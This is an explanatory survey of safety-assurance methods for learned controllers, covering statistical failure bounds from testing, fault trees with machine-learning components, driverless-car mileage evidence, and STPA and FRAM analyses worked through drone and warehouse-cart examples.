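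The trials must also be independent. Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones, and notes that neighbouring miles of driving share roads, weather and traffic. Suppose the drone team makes 100 approaches on each of 20 days, and outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.1. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the 2,000 trials by $1 + (100-1)\times 0.1$, which leaves the equivalent of 183 independent trials. If no approach fails, the upper limit is then about 1.6% instead of 0.15%.

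Bloomfield and Rushby attribute confidence in aviation software to engineers' strong understanding of how the program works, backed up by code reviews, static analysis and testing, rather than to billions of test hours. They know of no modern airliner accident caused by software that departed from its specification. Software-related accidents came from wrong or missing requirements, as in the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Assurance of learned components has to rely instead on black-box methods such as random testing and robustness checks, which in Bloomfield and Rushby's judgement "deliver very low confidence".

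Adding a second component reduces the testing needed. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours, and an independent monitor misses one such error in 32,000. Together they fail about once in a billion hours. Supporting the two figures takes roughly 96,000 failure-free hours for the controller and 96,000 failure-free demands on the monitor, which a large test programme could achieve. The reduction depends completely on the two components failing independently, which the drone and its monitor did not do in low sun. If such conditions are known, the analyst can work through the fault tree separately for each one and weight the results by the operating profile.

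### Reliability models and ranges for fault trees

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) start with a tolerable probability for the top event of a fault tree and work down the tree to the highest error rate allowed for the learned component. They then estimate the component's actual error rate from tests, and the developers retrain it if the rate is too high. The method covers classifiers, such as the software that recognises objects for an underwater robot, but not whole controllers.

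The method divides the space of possible inputs into cells smaller than the shortest distance found between two examples of different classes, so each cell should have one correct label. Statistical smoothing of collected data estimates how likely an input in use is to fall in each cell. Random samples from each cell show how often the network misclassifies inputs there. The overall error rate is the sum of the cells' error rates, each weighted by the cell's probability. This is the same formula as for the drone, with tens of thousands of cells instead of three conditions.

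On a small test problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a square, the method used 62,500 cells and estimated an error rate of 0.4891%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. That bound follows from the paper's formula only if the results column labelled as a variance actually contains standard deviations. If the label is correct, the bound should be close to 0.9%.

A more serious weakness concerns cells for which nobody has collected data. The method decides the correct label there by a vote among the network's own predictions, which assumes that the network does better than guessing in every cell. If the network gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, that label wins the vote and the cell counts as free of errors. The method therefore measures inconsistency in unfamiliar regions quite well, but it can't find a confident, uniform mistake, which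 is the kind of error a frozen network is likely to make on a situation missing from its training. The voting may also partly explain why the estimate is well below the network's 1.8% error rate on ordinary test points. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually collect balanced training data, with plenty of examples of every class, so these data may be a poor guide to how common each situation is in use.

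Once a team has an estimate and a margin, it needs to carry both through the fault tree, but standard analysis requires exact probabilities. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) separates natural fluctuation from ignorance of the true failure rates, and *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) gives a fast algorithm for calculating with imprecise values. Each basic event gets a set of nested ranges, from the most plausible values to the widest possible ones, and the algorithm computes the matching ranges for the top event. In an ordinary fault tree, making a part more likely to fail can never make the system less likely to fail, so the algorithm can simply calculate the ends of each top-event range from the corresponding ends of the input ranges.

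For the drone with separate sensors, a controller failure rate between 0.38% and 2.27% gives a collision probability between about 0.0001 and 0.0005 per approach, assuming that the monitor fails independently. Reporting that range instead of a single figure shows that the operating profile affects the collision probability more than most design changes would. Calculating the range from only the lowest and highest failure rates does not work for trees with NOT gates, such as the one for Jahanian's gas pipe.

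In *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, a paper from the nuclear field, Valiaveedu (2026) suggests collecting failure probabilities separately for bands of input, such as temperatures of 70 to 72 and 72 to 75 degrees. Each band would get a beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain probability, and the curve would narrow as test results accumulated. Because a computer can easily run a network many times, the data might be better than those for physical parts. The paper's example table lists the bands but leaves the probabilities blank, so the proposal has no results yet. Valiaveedu also wants risk models to treat AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming independence, and asks that engineers compare a self-adjusting system with its original version after each round of learning.

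### Uncertainty estimates made during operation

All these figures are averages fixed before the controller goes into service. A controller in fog could instead use a failure estimate specific to fog. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) note in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* that engineers normally estimate fault-tree probabilities only at design time. They propose that a learned component should supply an uncertainty value with each output. They define certainty as a lower bound, at a stated level of confidence, on the probability that the output is correct, and they apply this definition to one dangerous failure mode at a time.

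Groß and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that follows another closely. A learned component estimates how much grip the leading vehicle has on the road. Too low an estimate is dangerous, because the follower will expect the leader to brake gently and will drive too close. In the simplest design, the software compares the estimate's uncertainty with a fixed limit and, if the uncertainty is too high, substitutes the greatest grip the leader could have. A more refined design receives the uncertainty for every possible grip value and picks a value cautious enough to stay within the limit. Both designs have a version in which the limit depends on the situation, so that the vehicle can accept more uncertainty at low speed, where a collision would do less damage. Groß and colleagues conclude from simulations that taking the situation into account can shorten the following distance.

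The analyst can use the limit itself as the probability of the basic event "grip estimate too low", because the software stays within it by driving more cautiously whenever its uncertainty is high. But this only works if the uncertainty values are right, and a model that estimates uncertainty from past data can be wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, account for the surroundings when estimating safety. For the object detector of a self-parking car, they used hazard analysis and a fault tree to identify the conditions that affect detection, then combined these conditions with the uncertainty of the data and the model in a Bayesian network. While the car operates, the network uses current observations of the surroundings to calculate an expected safety level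 and its variance. This is a good use for a fault tree because the tree shows which conditions to watch.

*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes DARE, a method from Idaho National Laboratory. DARE scores each of a network's predictions between 0 and 1 according to how closely the input and the prediction match nearby training examples, then multiplies the score by the network's accuracy in training. If the result falls below a threshold, the control system ignores the prediction and uses something else.

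The laboratory tried this on a simulated nuclear reactor that was losing coolant flow. To help guide the response, a neural network estimated the temperature at the centre of the fuel, which is hard to measure directly. A prediction within 10 degrees Celsius counted as correct. The training data came from 125 simulated accidents, and each of three test sets contained 510,000 predictions. On accidents similar to the training data, the network alone made about 80,000 wrong predictions. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter rejected all of them, along with 10.8% of the correct ones. On colder accidents it again rejected every wrong prediction, but also 46% of the correct ones.

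The filter rejected a larger share of correct predictions on accidents that ran hotter than those in training. It accepted 161,077 predictions, all correct. Without it, the network had been right 401,410 times, so the filter rejected about 240,000 correct predictions, or 60%. (The laboratory reports 68%, but it counts every rejected prediction as correct, which conflicts with its count for the unfiltered network.) Operators would lose most of the network's help in the most severe accidents. The perfect record also depended on the filter's settings. When the laboratory tuned them to reject as little as possible on the training data, the filter accepted some wrong predictions on new accidents.

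Shorthill and colleagues also tried to turn the scores into a long-run reliability figure for use in fault trees. With an average score of 0.95, their first formula gave erratic results that fell towards zero as the number of predictions grew. They rejected it because software does not wear out, and suggested using the average score instead. But a system that fails independently on 5% of demands has only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 demands without a failure, so the fall is not so strange. More seriously, the score measures similarity rather than the probability that a prediction is correct. Every prediction that scored above 0.5 in the main tests was correct, so a score of 0.6 cannot have meant a 40% chance of error. Before using such scores in a fault tree, engineers would have to measure how often predictions at each score are wrong. The laboratory calls its reliability figure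 preliminary and recommends using the method to check predictions as they arrive.

Bye considers how much a safety claim should depend on these numbers. If a learned controller for a tank's level has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for that one job, and separate back-up systems can deal with the consequences of a failure. The safety claim then rests mainly on the conventional systems, so a rough failure rate for the controller would be good enough, as long as the back-ups don't fail in the same circumstances.

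### The driverless-car record

Driverless taxis provide much more operating data than any of these tests, and Waymo is the largest source. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's own disclosures of 170.7 million miles with no human driver across four metropolitan areas by the end of December 2025, and 200 million by February 2026.

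Published comparisons cover part of that distance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million Waymo miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Crashes with any reported injury were 80% less frequent, and police-reported crashes were 55% less frequent. A later comparison by the same group covered 56.7 million miles and found that, of eleven crash types, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. In insurance data covering 25.3 million miles, liability claims were 88% lower for property damage and 92% lower for injury than for human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% lower than for recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems.

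This is strong evidence about common kinds of crash in the places where the cars drove. It has an advantage over a fault tree because it does not depend on anyone listing the ways the software can fail. Insurance claims and crash reports are separate sources, and both show large reductions.

Evidence on deaths is much weaker because deaths are rare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate for human drivers at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles and 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At those rates, human drivers would have about 120 reported crashes over 56.7 million miles, but fewer than one death. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more often than human drivers would take roughly 210 to 270 million miles without a death. If nobody had died in Waymo's 200 million miles, the upper limit would be 1.5 deaths per 100 million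 miles, slightly worse than the human rate. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that the risk of death from autonomous vehicles would have to be 100 times lower than from human drivers for the public to tolerate it. Showing that by mileage alone would take more than 20 billion miles without a death. Crash counts also don't measure how close the uneventful miles came to a crash, so they give little warning of a rare disaster.

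A second difficulty is that many versions of the software drove the miles. According to Zhao, changes to the software, maps, traffic and weather can all make earlier evidence about vehicles less relevant. Suppose a company drives 15 million miles a month and installs new software every month. Each version would drive at most 15 million miles, and even with no deaths the upper limit on its death rate would be 20 per 100 million miles, about 15 times the human rate. The company could argue that each version is at least as safe as the last, and statisticians have methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next. That argument needs its own evidence, since even one training update can change what a network does in many situations, as happened in the Atari experiments on policy churn.

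Moving to a new city changes the operating profile. If the company has measured crash rates separately for rain, darkness and busy intersections, it can reweight them for the new city's mix of conditions, just as the drone's manufacturer could for the coastal town. It can't do this for conditions it has never driven in, such as snow for a company that has driven only in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

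## How STPA examines unsafe control actions

Test counts and road mileage measure how often a controller fails in the conditions it has met, but they don't identify which other conditions could cause trouble. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding those conditions. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens because nothing kept the system within its safety limits, whether or not a part had failed. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut off its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Its leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was normal for such sensors, but nobody had put this into the software requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

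No part of the lander broke, so a method that traces harm back through broken parts is of little use here. Leveson and Thomas share EUROCONTROL's objection to analysing a complex system piece by piece, but they don't follow its advice to study how things go right. An STPA analyst instead starts from the harm to be avoided and asks which commands could cause it. Leveson and Thomas regard a chain of failures as a special case of inadequate control, so an STPA should also cover broken parts. They report that STPA found everything older methods found, and more, in every comparison they mention, though they are hardly neutral judges.

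### From losses to requirements

For the delivery drone with its learned controller and run-time monitor, the analyst first lists the losses that the people involved want to avoid, such as an injury, damage to property or an undelivered parcel. The analyst then lists the hazards. The handbook defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and it limits the list to states that the designers can influence and want to prevent. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that might carry radioactive material towards a city, so their hazard is the release itself. For the drone, "drone closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation" is a hazard, but "drone in flight" is not, because the drone has to fly to be useful. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the drone must keep the minimum separation. A further constraint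 requires the drone to detect any breach of the first and act to avoid a collision.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The operator is at the top, the learned controller and the monitor are below, and the motors and airframe are at the bottom. Each controller has a control algorithm, which selects its commands, and a process model, its internal picture of what it controls. The diagram doesn't assume that every command takes effect or that all feedback arrives. Drawing it can already expose a mistake, such as making the operator responsible for stopping the drone without providing information about where it is.

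In the third step, the analyst asks how each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. A command that would lead to one in a particular context is an unsafe control action, and it takes one of four forms. The examples are for the drone's braking command.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not brake when a wall is within stopping distance |
| Given | The controller brakes hard while another drone follows close behind |
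| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller brakes more than 0.29 seconds after a wall comes into range in a strong tailwind |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller releases the brakes before the drone has stopped, with the wall still ahead |

The timing example is the earlier collision in which every part met its specification. In that tailwind, the braking distance leaves only 0.29 seconds for delays. For the third row, the analyst has to ask how late a control action can come before it is unsafe, which depends on the wind.

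Leveson and Thomas call the four forms provably complete. A command that is too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction counts as a case of "given". But the proof covers only the forms, not the contexts, so an analyst could fill in every row for the drone without thinking of low sun. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to list an unsafe control action even if a safeguard would catch it, since the safeguard might not work in the worst case. The drone's monitor therefore doesn't shorten the list, although it cut the collision probability in the fault tree by a factor of 50.

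The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The controller may break, its algorithm may be flawed, another controller may send it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft lands on a wet runway and its wheels slide without spinning up. The sensors correctly measure a low wheel speed, so the automatic brake's process model still shows the aircraft as airborne, and the brake does not engage. The analyst also looks for reasons a correct command might not take effect, such as a slow actuator. The analyst usually adds sensors to the diagram only at this stage, so this is the first good chance to notice that the drone's controller and monitor share a sensor. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal procedure for this step, partly because beginners get stuck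 on it and partly to make gaps easier to find.

Analysts then turn the results into requirements, which some authors count as a fifth step. For the drone, one requirement would be that sensing and deciding together take no more than 0.29 seconds in the worst approved tailwind, instead of the 0.4 seconds the manufacturer had allowed.

STPA does not produce a probability. Leveson and Thomas argue that a failure probability needs random events and that software doesn't fail at random. Pai's formula partly addresses that objection, because the randomness can come from the situations the software encounters. But with STPA's worst-case approach, an analyst can rank unsafe control actions by the seriousness of the loss, but not by how often they will occur. An STPA alone therefore can't support a claim that a risk is low enough.

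### Where a learned policy resists the method

Makers of AI-based robots have reasons to prefer STPA. The workshop slides *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026), about warehouse robots, argue that classical safety standards assume fully specified behaviour, a list of possible faults and one-time validation, and that none of these assumptions holds for large fleets of such robots. STPA doesn't need a list of faults, and its third step needs only a command and a context, so it works as well on a learned controller as on any other.

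The fourth step is harder. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, illustrate it with an automated aircraft that abandons a landing although it is short of fuel. The aircraft was slipping sideways at altitude, its process model treated this as too much crosswind for landing, and its algorithm required an immediate abort in a crosswind. An engineer can examine each of these links and repair the faulty one. A policy trained end to end, from sensor readings to commands, has no separate links to inspect, because its algorithm and whatever process model it has are spread over the same weights. An analyst who asks why the policy failed to brake can trace the cause no further than the policy itself, as in the fault tree.

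Bowers and Thomas describe one way to avoid this problem. In July 2023, the US Air Force first flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Before the flight, the test team used STPA, assuming that the networks "could do anything at any time", and looked for gaps in the rest of the system. The aircraft limited the size of each command and disabled the networks if speed or altitude went out of bounds. A remote pilot could also switch the networks off.

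The analysis found three main weaknesses:

- The limits on command size took no account of combinations or of what had come before. A network could send a series of permitted commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely.
- The testers could not easily change the speed and altitude bounds of the automatic cut-off, so they could only test it by flying up to the real limits.
- The remote pilot's display showed that the aircraft was in "autonomy mode", but this did not always mean that the network was in control.

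These findings required no knowledge of the network's weights and would also hold for its next version. But the aircraft's design was already fixed by the time the team made them, so some of the problems had to be handled through test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design. The approach can't show whether the network would ever command such a swing. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) likewise applies STPA to a neural controller with a monitor around it.

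The Air Force work took eleven days of training and analysis over three sessions. This is a modest amount of time for a flight test but a lot for a company that retrains its software every month. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried to reduce the work by having a language model draft the analysis of an app that recommends hiking trails. In a few minutes and for less than two dollars, it suggested 1,159 hazards, which the researchers and the model merged into 50. Some were useful, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. But the handbook advises no more than about ten system-level hazards because longer lists are hard to review, so the model may save work in drafting but add work in review.

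### RL-STPA and the simulated drone

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) attempt to analyse the policy itself. Because the network cannot be divided into parts, they divide its mission into phases. The policy still learns the whole mission at once, because training on separate phases could lose useful behaviour. The analysts then test it one phase at a time, disturb the conditions in each phase, and look for unsafe control actions in the recorded flights. They use the findings to change the reward or make the sequence of practice situations harder, then retrain the policy and repeat the analysis.

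They tried this on a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone that had to deliver a package in a forest. Its requirements included keeping at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and delivering within 0.5 metres of the target. The hazards were breaching the minimum separation, failing to reach the destination and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. After 20 million training steps with a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the team divided the mission into take-off and open flight, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They published results for obstacle avoidance only. In each run the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a point equally far beyond it. A special penalty scored how close it came:

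$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is the required distance and $d_{\text{lidar}}$ is the distance that the drone's laser scanner measures. A drone at half the required distance loses 2.5 points, and one that touches the tree loses 5.

The researchers then added wind. They reported the first two columns below, and the last two are calculated from those, assuming each figure comes from 20 runs.

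| Wind (m/s) | Success rate | Failures | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 14% |
| 2.25 | 100% | 0 | 14% |
| 4.5 | 95% | 1 | 22% |
| 9 | 55% | 9 | 65% |
| 18 | 40% | 12 | 78% |

With three trees close together and no wind, the success rate was 90%.

Performance clearly collapses at some wind speed between 4.5 and 9 metres per second. If the stronger wind made no difference, only about 0.4% of such experiments would produce a split at least as lopsided as one failure against nine. A single test in calm air would have missed this collapse.

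Senczyszyn and colleagues go further and conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles are like those in training. The results don't support this. One failure in 20 runs at that wind speed is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. Pooling all 60 runs at the three lowest wind speeds lowers the bound to about 8%, which is still very high for a drone that might meet dozens of trees in a day. Even if the true rate were the observed 5%, a flight past ten trees would fail about 40% of the time.

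More seriously, the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree even in still air, on runs that counted as successes. Breaching that separation is the first hazard on the study's list. In STPA, a hazard must be prevented because it leads to a loss in a bad enough environment, such as a gust at the wrong moment. By STPA's rules, then, the drone had already violated a safety constraint in the calm-air tests. The paper reports that the breaches did not lead to a loss and proposes a stronger penalty for flying too close, but it still calls the drone safe in these conditions.

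The paper describes the retraining plan, which was 3 million additional steps at each wind level, but omits the results for lack of space. In slides from seven months earlier, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report that training in wind raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. The slides don't include the separation after retraining or any check that the drone still flies as well in calm air. They also list the minimum separation as maintained in the baseline test, which the later paper contradicts.

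It is also unclear how much STPA contributed to the discovery. The four unsafe control actions in the study amount to not avoiding an obstacle, avoiding one that isn't there, avoiding one too late and avoiding one too weakly. An analyst could have written these before the first flight, and they don't mention wind or clusters of trees. The researchers found the weak spots by varying the conditions, much as Imrie and colleagues found theirs by starting missions near the obstacle. The study included no fault tree for comparison, and an analyst who thought of wind could have added it to one.

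The study also puts "too weak" under the form for wrong duration, although the handbook treats it as a kind of "given". As a result, the study has no entry for a drone that starts to turn but straightens out before it has cleared the tree.

The division into phases has a similar weakness. The team derived the phases from successful missions, so none covers recovery from a violent manoeuvre, even though failure to recover is one of the three hazards. Every test of obstacle avoidance also began at a set distance from the tree. In a full mission, the drone's speed and heading at that point would depend on the previous phase, and differences in them can grow in a sensitive control loop.

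Testing more conditions quickly multiplies the number of runs. The method's disturbances include noisy, delayed and partly blocked sensors, slow and noisy motors, wind and fog. Five levels of each of these seven would make 78,125 combinations, or more than 1.5 million runs at 20 runs each. The researchers propose concentrating on the critical regions, but the published results vary only wind and the arrangement of trees, and only separately. They acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases, that it finds correlations rather than causes inside the network, and that a simulator may lack some real dangers.

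### Bringing training into the diagram

Analysts who cannot read a learned policy can instead analyse the people and processes that produced it. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often self-driving road vehicles. Only two modelled development as well as operation, and none examined the internals of the trained model. Four used their analysis to write test cases, which is probably the most direct way to turn an STPA into evidence about a particular controller.

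Qi and colleagues extend STPA into a method called DeepSTPA and apply it to an emergency brake that uses DQN, the algorithm from the Atari experiments. They add the developers to the control structure as controllers who design the reward, choose the training settings and approve the result. The analyst can then list "incomplete reward function design" as an unsafe control action, whereas an ordinary STPA of the finished car would list only the brake's failure to act. The example of the delivery vehicle that always drives in reverse shows why the reward deserves this attention.

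DeepSTPA also analyses the layers of the network, but this part of the analysis produces little that an engineer could use. One of its unsafe control actions is an image-processing filter that is too large. Nobody issues that as a command while the car is driving, and it lacks the kind of context the handbook requires. The suggested remedies include storing past experience for reuse in training and balancing exploration against the best known action, both already standard parts of DQN. The analysis doesn't identify a road situation in which this brake would fail. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA as "partial" at finding hazards, but they based this on the number of control actions each could represent and did not test the brake. They also rate their method as slower and more difficult than ordinary STPA.

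*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to end-to-end driving, in which training adjusts the whole chain from sensors to steering together. It follows a highway autopilot through five stages, from the selection of training scenes to driving on the road. Of the 14 unsafe control actions it presents, 11 arise before the car goes on sale. For example, the developers leave out traffic weaving between lanes at a motorway junction, or they reward smooth cruising so heavily that merging becomes less safe.

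These entries are more specific than DeepSTPA's because they name a driving situation and the developer's mistake. In one chain, the car detects small road debris poorly because the training data has too few examples of it, which leads to a requirement for a dedicated collection of such examples. Kou and colleagues also design monitors for the car's motion, perception and planned path, and four levels of response, from asking the driver to take over to switching the system off.

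UniSTPA can examine the driving model's internals only because this kind of model keeps separate modules for perception, navigation and planning. A single network that turns camera images straight into steering would be as opaque as the drone's policy. The analysts also thought of the junction and the debris themselves, so the method still relies on somebody thinking of the situation. The case study is purely analytical, with no trained model or driving data, and it leaves quantitative methods to future work. A team with a real autopilot could test the debris chain with fairly little effort by measuring how often the car misses small objects, adding the examples, retraining and measuring again.

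## How FRAM models a system that works

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from ordinary work that goes well, whereas STPA starts from a loss. The analyst describes what has to happen for the work to succeed, notes how much each part normally varies, and looks for combinations of variation that could do harm. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, first described it in 2004. The letters then stood for "Functional Resonance Accident Model", as Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues (2020) recount in *Framing the FRAM*, a literature review that Hollnagel co-wrote. Early users decided that it was a method rather than a model, and that it suited complex work in general as well as accidents.

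### The four principles

Hollnagel (2018) bases the method on four principles in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, a short user guide. The first is that success and failure have the same sources. People do a job in much the same way whether it ends well or badly. Safety work that finds and removes the cause of an accident assumes that failure has separate sources, because otherwise removing the cause would also affect work that goes well.

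The second principle, approximate adjustment, explains why work varies. No instruction covers every situation, and time, tools and information are usually short, so people adapt what they do. Their adjustments are rough but normally good enough.

The third principle is emergence. The variation in one activity is rarely large enough to cause an accident, or even to count as a failure, but variations in several activities can combine to produce an outcome far out of proportion to any one of them. Hollnagel calls this combination functional resonance, which is the fourth principle. The name comes from physics, where small pushes at the right rhythm can make a swing go higher. The term is only an analogy, and the guide does not include a method for calculating a rhythm.

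Hollnagel wrote these principles about people and organisations, which he contrasts with machines. The first principle also holds for a frozen learned controller, since the same weights produce its good and bad commands. The second fits less well because, although a frozen policy responds differently to different situations, it makes no allowance for a shortage of time or information unless training happened to produce that behaviour. The theory therefore applies most directly to the people who work around the controller.

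### Functions and their six aspects

The analysis has four steps. In the first, the analyst lists the functions, which are the activities that the work requires, and names each with a verb, such as "to load the cart". A person, an organisation or a machine can carry out a function. The analyst then describes each function by up to six aspects. The table gives examples for the function "to choose the speed" in an invented warehouse, where a learned controller drives carts from a loading area to packing stations across an aisle that people use.

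| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A loaded cart |
| Output | The result | A speed command |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand but does not itself start the function | A free packing station |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up while it runs | Reports of where people are |
| Control | What supervises or regulates the function | A speed limit |
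| Time | Deadlines, durations and order | The delivery schedule |

Every aspect of a function has to be the output of some other function. Hollnagel illustrates this with instant noodles. "To wait until tender" has a time aspect of two to three minutes, so the analyst adds the function "to read the instructions" to supply that figure. Without a stopping rule the model would grow forever, so analysts treat some functions as background, meaning they assume the output stays constant during the work. In the warehouse, "to set the speed limit" is a background function.

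When the output of one function is an aspect of another, the two are coupled. A FRAM model contains all the couplings that could occur. In any particular situation only some of them occur, and analysts call that set an instantiation.

Hollnagel's claim that the method itself ensures a complete model, wherever the analyst begins, is true only in a formal sense. The FRAM software marks any aspect that lacks a partner, so it would catch a missing schedule, but it would miss a cleaner who leaves the aisle wet because no listed function needs a wet floor. STPA's list of contexts has the same gap.

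### Variability and couplings

In the second step, the analyst rates how each output can vary in timing and precision. An output can be too early, on time, too late or absent. It is precise if it meets the needs of the function that receives it, acceptable if that function has to adjust a little, and imprecise if somebody has to interpret or check it first.

A function's output can vary because of the function itself, its surroundings, or what arrives from functions upstream. Hollnagel's default assumptions are that human work varies quickly and by large amounts, organisations vary slowly but also by large amounts, and technology is stable unless there is reason to believe otherwise. There is such a reason for a learned controller, and the guide allows for it, noting that software can be so complicated that nobody really knows how it works. But the analyst has to remember to override the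 default, and the guide has no advice on how to rate a trained policy.

The third step is to follow the variation along the couplings of an instantiation. A function can damp or amplify the variation it receives. *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino, 2017) gives an example in which one function has to finish before another can begin. If the first finishes on time, it damps variation in the second. If it finishes late, the second loses time, and if it finishes too early, it may cause a false start.

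The fourth step is to manage the variation. Hollnagel's slides, *FRAM* (2017), list barriers, design changes and indicators to watch as ways to do this. An analyst can also recommend strengthening variation that helps, such as an informal habit that prevents delays.

### A worked example: the late cart

The warehouse has four functions that matter for a collision in the aisle. A person can step out from behind a shelf 2.4 metres ahead of a cart, so the cart has to stop within that distance.

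| Function | Normal output | Tolerance | Busy afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| To load the cart (a worker) | 100 kg, on time | Up to 150 kg and 20 s late | 150 kg, 20 s late |
| To report where people are (cameras) | 0.2 s old | Up to 0.6 s old | 0.6 s old |
| To choose the speed (the learned controller) | 1.5 m/s | Up to 2 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
| To brake (the cart) | Slows by 1.5 m/s each second | At least 1.2 m/s each second | 1.2 m/s each second |

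If $v$ is the speed, $t$ the age of the position report and $a$ the braking rate, the cart needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

This is 1.05 metres on a normal trip and 2.64 metres on the busy afternoon, when the cart hits the person even though all four outputs were within tolerance.

| What differs from normal | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.05 m |
| Heavy cart | 1.24 m |
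| Late cart | 1.58 m |
| Old position report | 1.65 m |
| Heavy cart and old report | 1.84 m |
| Late and heavy cart | 1.88 m |
| Late cart and old report | 2.34 m |
| All three | 2.64 m |

A collision happens only when all three variations occur together, and the couplings make that likely. When orders pile up, the worker falls behind and puts two orders on one cart to catch up, which is a sensible adjustment. The controller's training reward included a penalty for late deliveries, so the policy drives faster when the cart sets off late. This coupling amplifies the effect of the worker's delay. The aisle is also crowded at these times, so the cameras take longer to locate everyone.

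The same model can be used to identify possible changes. If the controller could not see the schedule, it would stay at 1.5 metres per second and the cart would stop in 1.84 metres. If it slowed to 1.2 metres per second whenever a position report was more than 0.4 seconds old, the coupling would damp the variation and the cart would stop in 1.32 metres.

FRAM did not supply any of these distances. Using only FRAM's terms, the analyst would have recorded a cart that was too late, a position report that was too late and a speed that was acceptable, and would then have had to judge whether the combination was dangerous, which the braking formula determined here. FRAM did show that a single cause, a rush of orders, pushes the load, the speed and the reports in the wrong direction at once. As with the drone in the tailwind, a fault tree would have no basic event to record, and an STPA analyst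 would have to think of the combination first.

### Work as done and work as imagined

The warehouse's written procedure might specify one order per cart, and a model built from that procedure would contain no heavy carts. Hollnagel calls the work described in the procedure "work as imagined" and the actual practice "work as done", and he wants FRAM models to describe work as done.

The people who do the work are the best source on how it is done, so Hollnagel's guide recommends interviewing them at the workplace and observing the work where possible. The interviewer should ask about routine rather than accidents. Suggested questions include how workers adjust to different conditions, what they do when information is missing, and which undesirable conditions they have learned to tolerate. A loader could mention doubled-up orders in answer to any of these, but probably not if asked about safety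 violations.

Hollnagel (2013), in *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment*, tried the method for the Swedish nuclear regulator on a plan to run two reactors at the Ringhals plant as one organisation. The documents described units, posts and responsibilities but hardly mentioned how people carried out their work, so he could model only two functions, planning and training, and conceded that he could not be very concrete about the change itself. He inferred the likely variation in these functions from eleven working conditions, such as staffing, time pressure and quality of communication, and rated four of these conditions as inadequate shortly after the merger. The ratings came from the plant's existing risk assessment, so the FRAM study added little of its own about Ringhals.

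Smith (2019), in *A New Systems Approach to Safety Management*, had better material. He interviewed three captains about navigating ships in the Arctic, used their accounts to map the functions involved, and recorded how they adapt to changing conditions. The sample is small, but each captain could describe variation that no manual contains.

Analysts cannot interview a learned controller, so the nearest equivalent is to record what it does. The gap between imagined and actual work can be just as wide as it is for people. The warehouse's developers imagined a controller that keeps to a speed limit and delivers promptly, but the logs would show that it speeds up when it is late. An engineer who thought to check could easily find this by plotting speed against delay.

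A system that is not yet in use has no work as done. Hollnagel says that analysts can still use FRAM to look for critical couplings in a future design, but they have to guess the variation. They can reduce the guesswork by studying similar warehouses and running the controller in simulation. However, if the simulated loader always follows the procedure, the simulation would not show the adjustment that causes the trouble.

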